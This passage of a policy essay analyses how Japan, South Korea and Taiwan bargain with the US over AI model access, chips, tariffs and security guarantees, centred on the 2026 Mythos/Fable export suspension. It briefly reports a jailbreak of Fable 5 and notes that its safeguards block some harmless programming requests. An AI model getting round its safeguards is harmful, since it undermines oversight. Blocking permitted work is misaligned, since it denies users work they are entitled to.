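Both countries also had a second supplier, OpenAI. On 29 May it agreed to give some Japanese financial institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, in coordination with the US government. In the Financial Services Agency transcript from that day, Katayama describes the American approach as setting a threshold of trustworthiness and admitting those who meet it. *Anthropic expands access to AI security model 'Mythos'* (Sehun Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea had decided to join OpenAI's own cybersecurity group.

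On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. Katayama confirmed that the Japanese government and some banks were among them. A Korean official confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined, and industry sources expected Samsung, SK Hynix and the mobile operator SK Telecom to follow, according to The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

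A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

The US government intervened three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day. The order also required Anthropic to apply for individual export licences and threatened financial penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude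 Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Accounts of the reason for the ban differ. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak* (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* summarises a Washington Post report of an older dispute. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. Officials checking the additions found a Korean telecom operator they suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites reporting by Wired that the operator was SK Telecom and that the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke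 the company's access days before the general ban. All three big Korean operators denied involvement.

The order probably did little immediate harm to Korean and Japanese security. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reports that the Korean organisations had not yet put the model to practical use. Katayama said on 16 June that a pause was not necessarily a major problem because Japan was still preparing its tests. It is unclear exactly what the allies lost. They had joined Glasswing to use Mythos Preview, but the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Korean press reports still treated the country's Mythos access as blocked.

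The way Washington made the decision was more troubling for allies. Four days after the order, Katayama had still received no precise official explanation, according to the Financial Services Agency transcript. Katayama was also worried that three days of worldwide release might already have increased the danger from attackers, and wanted to speed up testing with the second supplier. Katayama said that if Washington was going to control what companies could disclose, Japan would be satisfied with "most-favored" treatment. This is a modest request, because a most-favoured clause entitles a country only to what the best-treated foreign country gets, and on 12 June no foreign country got anything.

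Americans regained access first. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners.

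Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments on security and reporting (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European legislators called this American power a "kill switch". At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier notice from the US government of any similar steps (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

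### Whether production was part of the bargain

Nothing public suggests that either government offered chips, or threatened to withhold them, in return for Mythos. Katayama argued for access on financial grounds. Banks depend on cross-border transactions, and a huge number of instant payments pass between Japan and the United States, so a successful attack on a Japanese bank could hurt American ones. According to the Financial Services Agency's record of a 2 June press conference, Katayama was asked whether the Japanese government had paid anything, said no, and described the arrangements as contracts between private parties.

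The access may have been part of a looser exchange. In May Katayama and Bessent discussed critical mineral supplies at the same meeting as AI, and the Financial Services Agency transcript of 3 June describes the access as one result of wider talks between the two ministries. Governments often trade favours across subjects without recording them. Still, the minister had good reason to tell voters about a favourable bargain, and mentioned no link to production.

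The choice of other recipients also suggests that access was not traded for chips. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which makes no chips, was due to receive Mythos too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic said the common feature of its partners was software so widely used that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Samsung would fit Anthropic's description even if it did not make memory chips.

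Production and access are more closely linked between companies. In May Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron all invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners" and said the relationships would help it expand its compute. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* reports that Samsung's stake was expected to prepare the way for a deal to design or make Anthropic's chips. Micron's arrangement went further, combining its investment with supply agreements and the use of Claude across the company, according to StorageReview.

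Within days of the funding round, Korean newspapers named Samsung and SK Hynix among the likely recipients of Mythos. No announcement made access a condition of the investment or of memory supply, though the timing suggests a link. Any large customer can buy the kind of Claude access Micron had. The companies' stakes in Anthropic did not protect them from the 12 June order, because the government that issued it had made no agreement with them.

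The most useful lesson of the episode for a host is that a developer can promise early use, good prices and plenty of capacity, but not that its own government will allow them. South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic during the suspension. According to Anthropic, the two will test the safety of models in Korean and exchange information about cyber threats. Both are useful, and an AI company can deliver them, but a guarantee of continued access would need the US government's signature.

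### Using chip manufacturing to secure access

Some Koreans concluded that their country should have used its position in the chip industry. Two days after the order, Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, argued in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* that South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner with continued access to the best AI. He reasoned that no advanced model can run without semiconductors.

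The United States depends on South Korean memory, but it already buys that memory with money. South Korea can get more in return only if it offers something extra, such as priority during a shortage, or if Washington believes that supply might otherwise stop. An offer is easier to arrange than a threat, and whether a host country could credibly threaten to withhold chips is a separate question. Seoul could, for example, guarantee American buyers a fixed share of new memory output until the big new plants open in 2028, in exchange for a government-level promise that Korean users will get each new model on the same day as American users.

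Such an offer would not by itself overcome the security objection Washington raised in June. Lim expected the United States to admit only trusted countries with extremely rigorous cybersecurity. If the reports are right, a suspected Chinese connection was enough to cancel access for SK Telecom, which belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix. The ally would therefore have to offer good security along with the chips. Good security would also reduce one of the leader's risks in granting access, that a model leaks through the ally.

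The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* suggests another way for allies to benefit from their role in production. Because Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany hold important parts of the supply chain, no export control regime for frontier AI can work without them. On this view, allies could ask for a say in the rules in return for enforcing them. This seems easier for a friendly government to demand than model access in exchange for memory chips, since both sides can present it as cooperation against a common rival. It also fits what the safety institutes asked for in July.

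### South Korea's own models and data centres

A host can also reduce its need for access by building its own AI. South Korea started before the Mythos affair. In June 2025 it announced a project to develop models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign developer. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an article for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells to investors, describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen groups applied and five entered the first round. The government supplied all five with data and three of them with the use of about 3,000 high-end GPUs. Roughly every six months, judges eliminate the weakest group and move its resources to the others. Two winners should remain at the end of 2026.

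The results are mixed. The government disqualified the internet company Naver after the first round because part of its model came from China's Alibaba. Its replacement, Motif, had fewer than 30 employees and 768 modern GPUs. Motif spent about $15 million on computation, including experiments, and produced what Kan and colleagues consider the best open model from outside China. The judges eliminated it in August. It had the best benchmark scores but came last in expert review and in user tests, which were not blind. Kan and colleagues think eliminating it was a mistake and warn that Motif may now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips.

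Motif's result shows that almost any rich country can afford a respectable national model, but not that South Korea can reach the frontier. The whole project has a budget of about $350 million, which is tiny compared with what American developers spend, and Lim thinks it would be extremely difficult for its models to replace the world's best.

A Korean model doesn't have to be the best to help South Korea in bargaining. It gives the country a better fallback, and therefore better terms, even if the country never has to rely on it. The danger is that officials come to believe their model is nearly as good as the American ones. Leicht warns that governments may then force companies and ministries to use the domestic model, or put off negotiating for imports until it is too late.

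South Korea's plan for data centres is far larger. In July 2026 it announced $919 billion of investment, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. SK Group is to build most of the capacity. Much of it will probably go to Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Kan and colleagues, but South Korea could redirect part of it to its own models if it had to.

South Korea would still depend on the United States for these data centres, because it has no large domestic supplier of advanced AI processors. Its start-ups Rebellions and FuriosaAI remain well behind Nvidia. SK Telecom plans a 2-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest chips. The site would probably need several hundred thousand of them, well above the threshold in the draft American export rule. South Korea would be swapping some of its dependence on American models for dependence on American chips. That is still an improvement,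 because in a dispute it could keep using the chips it already had, whereas it might lose access to hosted models.

The chip deals are also the closest thing so far to an exchange of production for compute. SK Telecom's site will use memory from SK Hynix, which belongs to the same group. Kan and colleagues believe that Nvidia has probably obtained favourable memory prices and large volume commitments for 2027 as the relationship has deepened. The public announcement includes neither a guaranteed number of chips for South Korea nor priority in receiving them. If their estimate is right, the Korean side has made firm concessions on memory and received, at least publicly, only a closer relationship. Those concessions would also set SK Hynix's shareholders, who want the highest price for memory, against a government that wants data centres.

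Japan is spreading its risks with less money. It wants access to models from several developers, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). By July, it had also offered its own AI to partners such as India and Malaysia because it feared foreign restrictions on software, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

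### Weaker versions for allies

An ally that secures a promise of access might still receive a weaker model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will keep its most powerful systems for domestic use and give allies versions that are delayed, monitored, limited or revocable. Washington has sometimes sold allies very capable weapons while keeping the best for itself. But the supplier of a hosted model can change what the model does at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery.

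Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how easily a developer could make a lower-grade model for export. They are one model with different safeguards, so the lower grade needs no new training. When Fable's safeguards block a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the safeguards to block some harmless requests too, and the update that followed the June order blocks more of them during routine programming. Americans get the same version of Fable as foreign users, but a government could require safeguards that vary by nationality.

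The order of release offers some evidence of national tiers, since American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. In late June, OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. But Fable 5 became available again worldwide on a single day, and developers have strong commercial reasons to sell their best product everywhere. Lower-grade access for allies seems most likely in cybersecurity and military work, where a leak would do the most harm, and least likely in ordinary business.

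A host can protect itself by defining the quality of model access in the agreement. A promise of "frontier access" would give the host almost no protection, because the leader could meet that promise with an older or heavily restricted model. A better agreement would require the same version that American customers of the same type receive, with a maximum delay in days and notice of any change. The host would then need to check that it was getting that version. South Korea's AI Safety Institute will already be evaluating Anthropic's models in Korean, and it could run the same tests through American and Korean accounts. These tests would detect a weaker version served to Korean accounts, but not a stronger model that the leader had released to no one.

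### How much open models reduce the value of a guarantee

The value of a guarantee, like the price a sole seller of AI can charge, depends on the next best model the host could use. Suppose a frontier model adds 100 a year to a host's economy and the best open-weight model would add 80. If the host can switch at once, losing the frontier model for a year costs it 20 rather than 100, and an 18-day suspension like the one in June costs it about 1. If the open model fell behind and added only 40, both losses would triple.

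In late 2026, Chinese models seem fairly close to Fable 5 for ordinary work. The German Marshall Fund says they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model posed no special danger, and the test covered only one small set of flaws, but the result suggests that a determined programmer could get nearly everything the June order withheld from other sources.

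In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender may need a model at least as good as the attacker's. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. But in June it expected many competitors to have models of the same class as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and in May Katayama thought China could catch up within six months or a year. A host that traded a long-term supply of memory for early use of a particular model would make a poor bargain, because it would still owe memory after the model's advantage had gone. It should instead ask for the right to use each new model.

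Open models carry their own risks. They are usually a generation behind the frontier, according to Leicht, and their developers can stop releasing them. Licences are also becoming stricter. According to Kan and colleagues, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. A model a host has already downloaded will keep working, but the host may have no successor to it in 2028. Chinese models could also give a host a reason to move closer to China, though it can download one without changing its alliances.

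Open models make guaranteed access to the leader's models less valuable and compute more valuable, because a host needs chips to run them. While open models remain close to the best American ones, a host with limited bargaining power would do better to ask for a firm allocation of processors, which it could use with any model. If an intelligence explosion put American models far ahead, chips running last year's open model would be a poor substitute, and guaranteed access could become the leader's most valuable offer. A host would need to obtain that guarantee while the gap is still small, since the leader would have much less reason to grant it on easy terms afterwards.

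## Technology sharing and security guarantees as payment

A host could ask the leader for industrial know-how or military protection instead of AI or chips. Both can outlast a particular AI model. If the two governments fall out, the host's engineers still know how to run the new kind of plant, and its army keeps the missiles it has already received. Know-how and protection are also harder for the leader to give, because sharing technology may create competitors and promising protection may draw the leader into a war.

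### Designs, know-how and nuclear technology

*Technology sharing* is the transfer of knowledge that lets a host make something it could not make before. The simplest form is a licence, under which a company in the leader's country lets a foreign company use a patented or secret process for a fee. Joint research transfers more knowledge, because engineers who work together learn skills from each other that manuals don't contain. A leader whose AI had designed better robots or more automated plants could also share the designs. Governments guard nuclear and military technology, such as submarine reactors, most closely.

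A design is worth most to a host that could build from it but could not have developed it alone. Japan's robot makers already have the staff and machine tools to turn a better robot arm into a product, so designs would suit Japan well. Permission to do what a host can already do is worth very little. Japan has had American consent to reprocess spent nuclear fuel since the 1980s. South Korea has wanted the same consent for many years and would offer much more in return for it.

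Unlike hosted AI, a design stays with the host if the leader cuts off access, but it may soon become obsolete. If AI keeps improving robots during an industrial explosion, this could happen before the host finishes building the plant for it. Joint research would normally help by teaching the host to produce the next design itself, but its engineers would learn less if AI systems were doing most of the research.

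Export law also hinders joint research. Kim explains that American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and that South Korea has its own controls on providing or teaching strategic technology. It is unclear whether either set of rules covers a researcher in Silicon Valley who logs in to study a colleague's model on a server in Seoul. A host that accepts joint research as payment should get the export licences in the same agreement.

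### Treaties, troops, weapons and statements

A *security guarantee* is a commitment by the leader to help defend the host. A treaty is the most formal kind, and leaving one is slow and embarrassing. Troops stationed in the host country strengthen the guarantee beyond what a treaty can, because an attacker would probably have to kill some of them, and the leader would then find it hard to stay out. Weapons help the host even if the leader never sends forces, although they need spare parts and ammunition. Declared policy is the easiest kind of guarantee to give, and a president can change it with a single statement.

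Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States and no US garrison, so it would gain the most from either. South Korea and Japan already have both, so another statement of support adds little. They have more reason to ask for a lasting troop presence, or for the means to depend less on the United States.

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that any ally has. *Abandonment* is the danger that the other ally will leave the alliance or fail to help when needed. *Entrapment* is the danger of being dragged into a war over the other ally's interests. Reducing one usually increases the other, because a state that ties itself more closely to its ally is less likely to be abandoned but more likely to end up in its ally's wars. The state also loses bargaining power, since an ally that is sure of its support has less reason to offer something in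 return.

Factories affect both fears. A leader is less likely to abandon a host while it needs the host's chips. But the factories give the leader's rival a reason to attack or blockade the host in a conflict that began somewhere else. South Korea has some cause to worry about this. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), published after a summit with President Lee Jae Myung, commits the two countries to strengthening American conventional deterrence against "all regional threats to the Alliance", including North Korea. That wording could easily cover China, where Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants.

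Entrapment looks different for Taiwan, because a war over the island would be about Taiwan's own future. But China might attack sooner to stop the American AI buildout, and Taiwan would then suffer for a race in which it was only a supplier. Abandonment is the more familiar worry. In polls over the past five years, Taiwanese people were about evenly split on whether the United States would send soldiers if China invaded, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

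Washington has long refused to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, partly so that no government in Taipei declares independence expecting American forces to defend it. A firm guarantee would remove that restraint on Taipei, which is one reason Washington would want a lot in return for one.

James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) treats an alliance as a trade between two goods. *Security* is a state's ability to keep what it has, and *autonomy* is its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A strong state often gives a weaker one security and receives autonomy in return, in the form of military bases or support for its foreign policy. Japan's 2023 restrictions on chipmaking equipment fit this pattern because Japan gave up some control of its trade policy to help an American campaign against China.

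In Morrow's data from 1815 to 1965, unequal alliances of this kind formed more easily and lasted longer than alliances in which both members wanted the same thing. Alliances also broke more often after a large change in either member's power. That is a bad sign for hosts, because an industrial explosion would change the balance of power faster than anything in those 150 years. A leader with enough robots might no longer need foreign bases or factories. A host that had grown very rich might also decide it could defend itself, though this seems less likely if the leader is growing faster.

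### What the hosts received in 2025 and 2026

The United States made trade agreements with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between July 2025 and February 2026. The three governments promised very large investments in American industry and mainly received lower tariffs in return.

| Host | Tariffs | Technology | Security | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15 per cent on most goods and on cars | None in the implementing order | None in the implementing order | New duties proposed, with a 15 per cent cap |
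| South Korea | 15 per cent on most goods and on cars; chip duties no worse than a comparable supplier's | Approval for nuclear-powered submarines; support for a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing | Nuclear protection and troop presence reaffirmed | Same cap; no deal on submarine fuel |
| Taiwan | 15 per cent on most goods; some duty-free chip imports for companies that build US plants | No specific transfer | None listed | Same cap; $14 billion arms package on hold |

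The tariff cuts were relief from duties that the United States had just imposed or threatened. In terms of Nash's rule, Washington lowered the hosts' fallbacks and then restored part of the loss in return for concessions. South Korea had paid no duty on most of its exports to the United States under a free trade agreement in force since 2012, but by late 2025 its government was presenting a 15 per cent tariff as an achievement.

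Japan settled first. The presidential order *Implementing the United States-Japan Agreement* (Federal Register, 2025) sets a tariff of 15 per cent, which includes any ordinary duty already charged on a product. The rate for cars is also 15 per cent, although Japan's negotiators had spent months asking the United States to remove its special duty on cars altogether. The only military item in the order is a Japanese promise to buy American defence equipment. The order lets the president change the terms if Japan fails to meet its commitments, but gives Japan no remedy if the United States does the same. In October 2025 the United States also signed memoranda with Japan and South Korea on joint work in fields such as AI and quantum computing, but they promise cooperation and do not transfer any particular technology.

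Under its tariff deal with South Korea, if the United States taxes imported semiconductors, it intends to give South Korea terms at least as good as those in any future agreement covering as much chip trade as South Korea's. Taiwan was the obvious candidate for such an agreement. The clause protected South Korea from ending up with worse terms because it settled early, and Japan's finance minister later wanted similar "most-favored" treatment for AI. However, the protection is limited because the United States decides which agreements are comparable.

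Taiwan signed a memorandum with the United States in January 2026 and a fuller trade agreement in February. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States may import chips duty-free, up to a limit based on the capacity they add. The February agreement promises a "high-tech strategic partnership", but the technology seems to move mostly to the United States. According to the USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the United States agrees only to "consider" supporting finance for critical industries in Taiwan, while Taiwan plans to buy almost $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029.

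The United States wanted to cut tariffs only after Taiwan's legislature had approved the agreement, but Taiwan's negotiators persuaded it to act sooner, Taiwan News reports. They had less success in making the cuts secure. A week after President Lai Ching-te presented the agreement to the public, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the general tariffs did not authorise them. The US government replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff on all imports. Taiwan had negotiated an average rate of 12.33 per cent, according to the Taipei Times (2026), so for a while countries that had conceded nothing faced a lower rate than Taiwan had negotiated.

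Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the ruling left the main benefits intact. That was partly true, because some concessions rested on other laws. In May the United States capped its duties on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15 per cent, as the January memorandum had promised. The treatment of chips was still unsettled, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*.

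The government then began rebuilding the general tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports a 10 per cent duty on certain Taiwanese goods from July. The duty on South Korean goods is now 12.5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). On 25 November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had harmed American commerce by building too much manufacturing capacity. It proposed further duties, which cannot start until after a hearing on 25 January.

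It is odd to accuse countries of structural excess capacity when their factories can't keep up with American orders for memory and servers. The office cited South Korea's industrial plans and cheap loans from state banks. Japan denied the excess capacity, expressed regret and raised the matter with Washington, according to 詹 (2026), in *美301條款調查東亞兩國也遭殃！ 日本表遺憾 韓國則這麼說*. South Korea's trade ministry was calmer because American officials had shown it the main findings in advance and said they would respect the tariff deal.

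The agreements have held so far in that the proposed tariffs stop at the agreed ceiling. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) lists the rates for other countries, from which we can estimate what an agreement is worth. India would face a tariff of 17 per cent with a final agreement and 25 per cent without one, while Vietnam would face 20 per cent with one and 35 per cent without.

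Supplying the AI buildout does not seem to have brought Taiwan and South Korea a lower US tariff on general goods. Both face a 15 per cent rate, the same as Switzerland, which has no chokepoint comparable to TSMC's or SK Hynix's. Singapore's rate is 10 per cent. Taiwan and South Korea could still receive a discount on chip duties, and Washington might have demanded more from them if it had needed them less.

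Taiwan's legislators have little room to ask for more. Muthoo's account of public commitments suggests that a sceptical parliament can help a government bargain, because the other side knows that parliament would reject a worse deal. But in June, academics quoted by 廖 (2026), in *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警*, warned that the United States might raise tariffs if the legislature rejected the agreement, and that Section 301 sets no upper limit on them. Rejecting the agreement would therefore not guarantee that Taiwan kept the old terms.

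### South Korea's submarines

Besides tariff relief, South Korea received security assurances. In the joint fact sheet, the United States reaffirmed that it would defend South Korea with all its capabilities, including nuclear weapons, and referred to the "enduring presence" of its troops without giving a number. South Korea already had these commitments. In the same document, it set out plans to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and provide $33 billion in support for the American forces.

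Most of the new items gave South Korea more autonomy, in Morrow's sense. Washington approved its plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines, which can stay underwater far longer than diesel ones. It also supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The two countries agreed to keep working towards giving Seoul wartime command of its own forces, which an American general would currently lead along with American troops.

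None of this seems to have been given in exchange for memory chips. The fact sheet puts the nuclear items beside South Korea's promise to help rebuild American shipbuilding, so the shipyards at Geoje and Ulsan may have mattered more than the chip plants. A host may get more from a leader by helping it with an industry it has lost than by supplying a product it can already buy.

When the United States approved the submarines, it promised to work on ways to find fuel, the hardest part, but named no supplier, quantity or date. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened only in June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). In September the two governments were still discussing changes to their civil nuclear agreement (The Korea Times, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026).

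Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* that by November South Korea and the United States had held one vice-ministerial meeting about South Korea's planned submarines and had no fuel deal. Seoul wants a separate military agreement like the one that lets the United States and Britain help Australia build nuclear submarines. Congress would examine the agreement, and the November elections gave both chambers to the Democrats, who have traditionally been cautious about spreading nuclear technology. Frederick Fleitz, a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council, said the commitments seemed to have stalled.

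The timing is poor for South Korea even if the talks succeed. The big new memory plants should start to relieve the shortage in 2028, but the country's first nuclear submarine should enter service only in the late 2030s. South Korea would have supplied its scarcest chips about ten years before receiving the submarine, and would need American fuel and cooperation throughout. A host that wants such technology should ask for as much of it as possible, including the fuel contract, while its own product is still scarce.

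### Weapons for Taiwan

The summaries of Taiwan's two agreements list no military commitment. Arms sales have been handled separately. In January 2026, the month of the chip memorandum, Congress approved a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences. The White House has not given final approval, and President Donald Trump has said the package could be a "negotiating chip" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Wu (2026), in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, dates the pause to Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping in May.

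Other help has continued. An earlier package worth $11 billion is going ahead, and Taiwan received its first five long-delayed F-16V fighters in October and November. The American mission in Taipei published a photograph of the two coast guards on a joint patrol, which is rare. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert quoted by ABC News, thinks missile deliveries are late because factories can't produce enough, especially while American forces are using the same weapons against Iran. That explains the late deliveries but not why a president would withhold a signature.

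Declared policy has changed less. After the two presidents met again on 19 November, Chinese state media reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American governments have used that phrase for decades, whereas saying that the United States "opposes" independence would have been a real concession to Beijing.

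### Whether chipmaking protects Taiwan

Some people in Taiwan and elsewhere think the island's chip plants already act as a security guarantee. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the name *silicon shield* for this idea around 2000. In September 2026, a senior Taiwanese diplomat made a similar argument, saying that American weapons for Taiwan serve American interests because they protect the island's freedom and help it supply the world with semiconductors (AsiaOne, *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The silicon shield argument holds only if the AI-leading state needs the plants, this need makes it more likely to defend them, and the attacker believes that it would.

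The United States depends on Taiwan because nobody could replace TSMC's chipmaking or packaging within a year. But Washington is trying hard to end this dependence, and the January memorandum rewards Taiwanese companies for helping. Taiwan is therefore giving up some of its future importance in exchange for lower tariffs. Taiwan's government can slow this down by keeping the most advanced production at home, but the protection this gives depends on American factories lagging behind, which Taiwan does not fully control.

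It is less clear that a leader that needs the plants will defend them. In an invented example, China has a 4 per cent chance of attacking in any year if there is no guarantee, and an attack would destroy plants worth 300 to the leader. The leader's expected loss is 12 a year. A guarantee reduces the chance of attack to 1 per cent but commits the leader to fight if China attacks, and it would lose another 500 in the war. Its expected loss with the guarantee is 1 per cent of 800, or 8 a year, so the leader benefits from giving it.

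That result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the guarantee reduces the chance of attack only to 2 per cent, the leader's expected loss rises to 16 and it would do better to promise nothing. The same is true if new plants at home cut the value of Taiwan's plants from 300 to 100, because the leader would then expect to lose 6 a year with the guarantee and 4 without it.

Even when the numbers favour a guarantee, the leader may have reason not to honour it. Chip plants need steady electricity, imported chemicals and regular visits from foreign engineers, so a war would probably stop production whoever won. After an attack has begun, the leader can still save itself the 500 by staying out, and fighting would not bring the plants back. The need for chips is therefore a much stronger reason to prevent a war than to fight one. A leader could also try to prevent a war by giving the attacker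 some of what it wants, such as fewer arms sales to Taiwan.

The events of 2026 fit this worry. The White House paused the arms package in the second quarter, the same quarter in which TSMC's market share reached a record. One pause is weak evidence, and analysts quoted by Wu expect sales to resume. But if dependence on Taiwanese chips automatically produced American support, the package should have been easier to approve in 2026 than in any earlier year.

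The United States also has interests in Taiwan that don't depend on chips. The Taiwan Relations Act dates from 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, and the island's position off the Chinese coast would matter to the American and Japanese navies even if it made no chips. These interests weaken the claim that chips protect Taiwan, but they also mean that American protection need not end when the United States has its own chip plants.

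The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to judge. If a failed invasion would be disastrous enough, even a moderate chance of American intervention could deter China, so deliberate vagueness from Washington about whether it would fight may work. China also buys many chips from Taiwan and would lose them in a war. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should increase this loss by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

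An AI race weakens that threat. American export controls already keep the most advanced AI chips made in Taiwan away from Chinese buyers, so losing those production lines would hurt the United States far more than China. If Chinese leaders thought AI was about to give the United States a permanent advantage, they might see destroying the plants as a benefit of war. China also claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, and its leaders may consider Taiwan worth a severe recession.

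Taiwan can't do much about Beijing's priorities, but it can choose what to ask for while its plants are still indispensable. Weapons delivered in the next few years would keep some of their value after the United States had built its own plants, and Taiwan could use them whether or not American troops came. They are also easier for Washington to provide than a treaty, because they don't commit it to a war. So far, Taiwan has used the plants' importance mainly to get tariff relief, which the United States has already had to re-establish once under a different law.

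## What the leader could do without its hosts

The leader's fallback is the machinery it could still get if a host stopped selling. A better fallback gives the leader a larger share of any deal. It can improve its fallback by storing goods in advance, finding other suppliers, moving plants to its own territory, and using AI and robots to build new ones.

An AI server needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one limits how many servers the leader can build. If s₁ is the share of the normal supply of one part that the leader could still get, s₂ the share of another, and so on, its output of new servers is roughly the smallest of these shares:

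output = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

If Taiwan and South Korea both stopped supplying the United States, it could build at most about a tenth of the usual number of servers, however many processors it had. Micron has 18 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and companies other than TSMC do about 10 per cent of advanced packaging. Even a tenth may be too high, because Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. After a year or so, the estimate would become too low, because companies would redesign their products and switch production lines from phones to AI.

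A new plant improves the leader's fallback only if it makes the scarcest part. If the United States replaced all of Taiwan's chipmaking and packaging, it would still be short of memory chips from South Korea.

### Stocks and other suppliers

Stockpiles help from the first day of a dispute, but finished AI chips are expensive to store. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre with modern chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens. Stored chips earn nothing, and because companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, a year in storage uses up between a sixth and a third of their working life. Wafers and spare parts for chipmaking machines are cheaper to keep, but they help only a leader with its own chip plants.

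The leader could also end up with a stock of chips by accident. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips may sit in warehouses if they arrive before a data centre has electricity. Those chips would cover the first months of a stoppage.

The largest stock is the computers already running. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies have 100 units of computing power, plan to reach 200 within a year and normally retire a quarter of their machines each year. They would need to install 125 units. With a tenth of the normal supply, they could install only 12.5. They would end the year with 87.5 units, or 112.5 if they kept the old machines running. American AI would keep working at about its present scale, but with about half the computing power planned.

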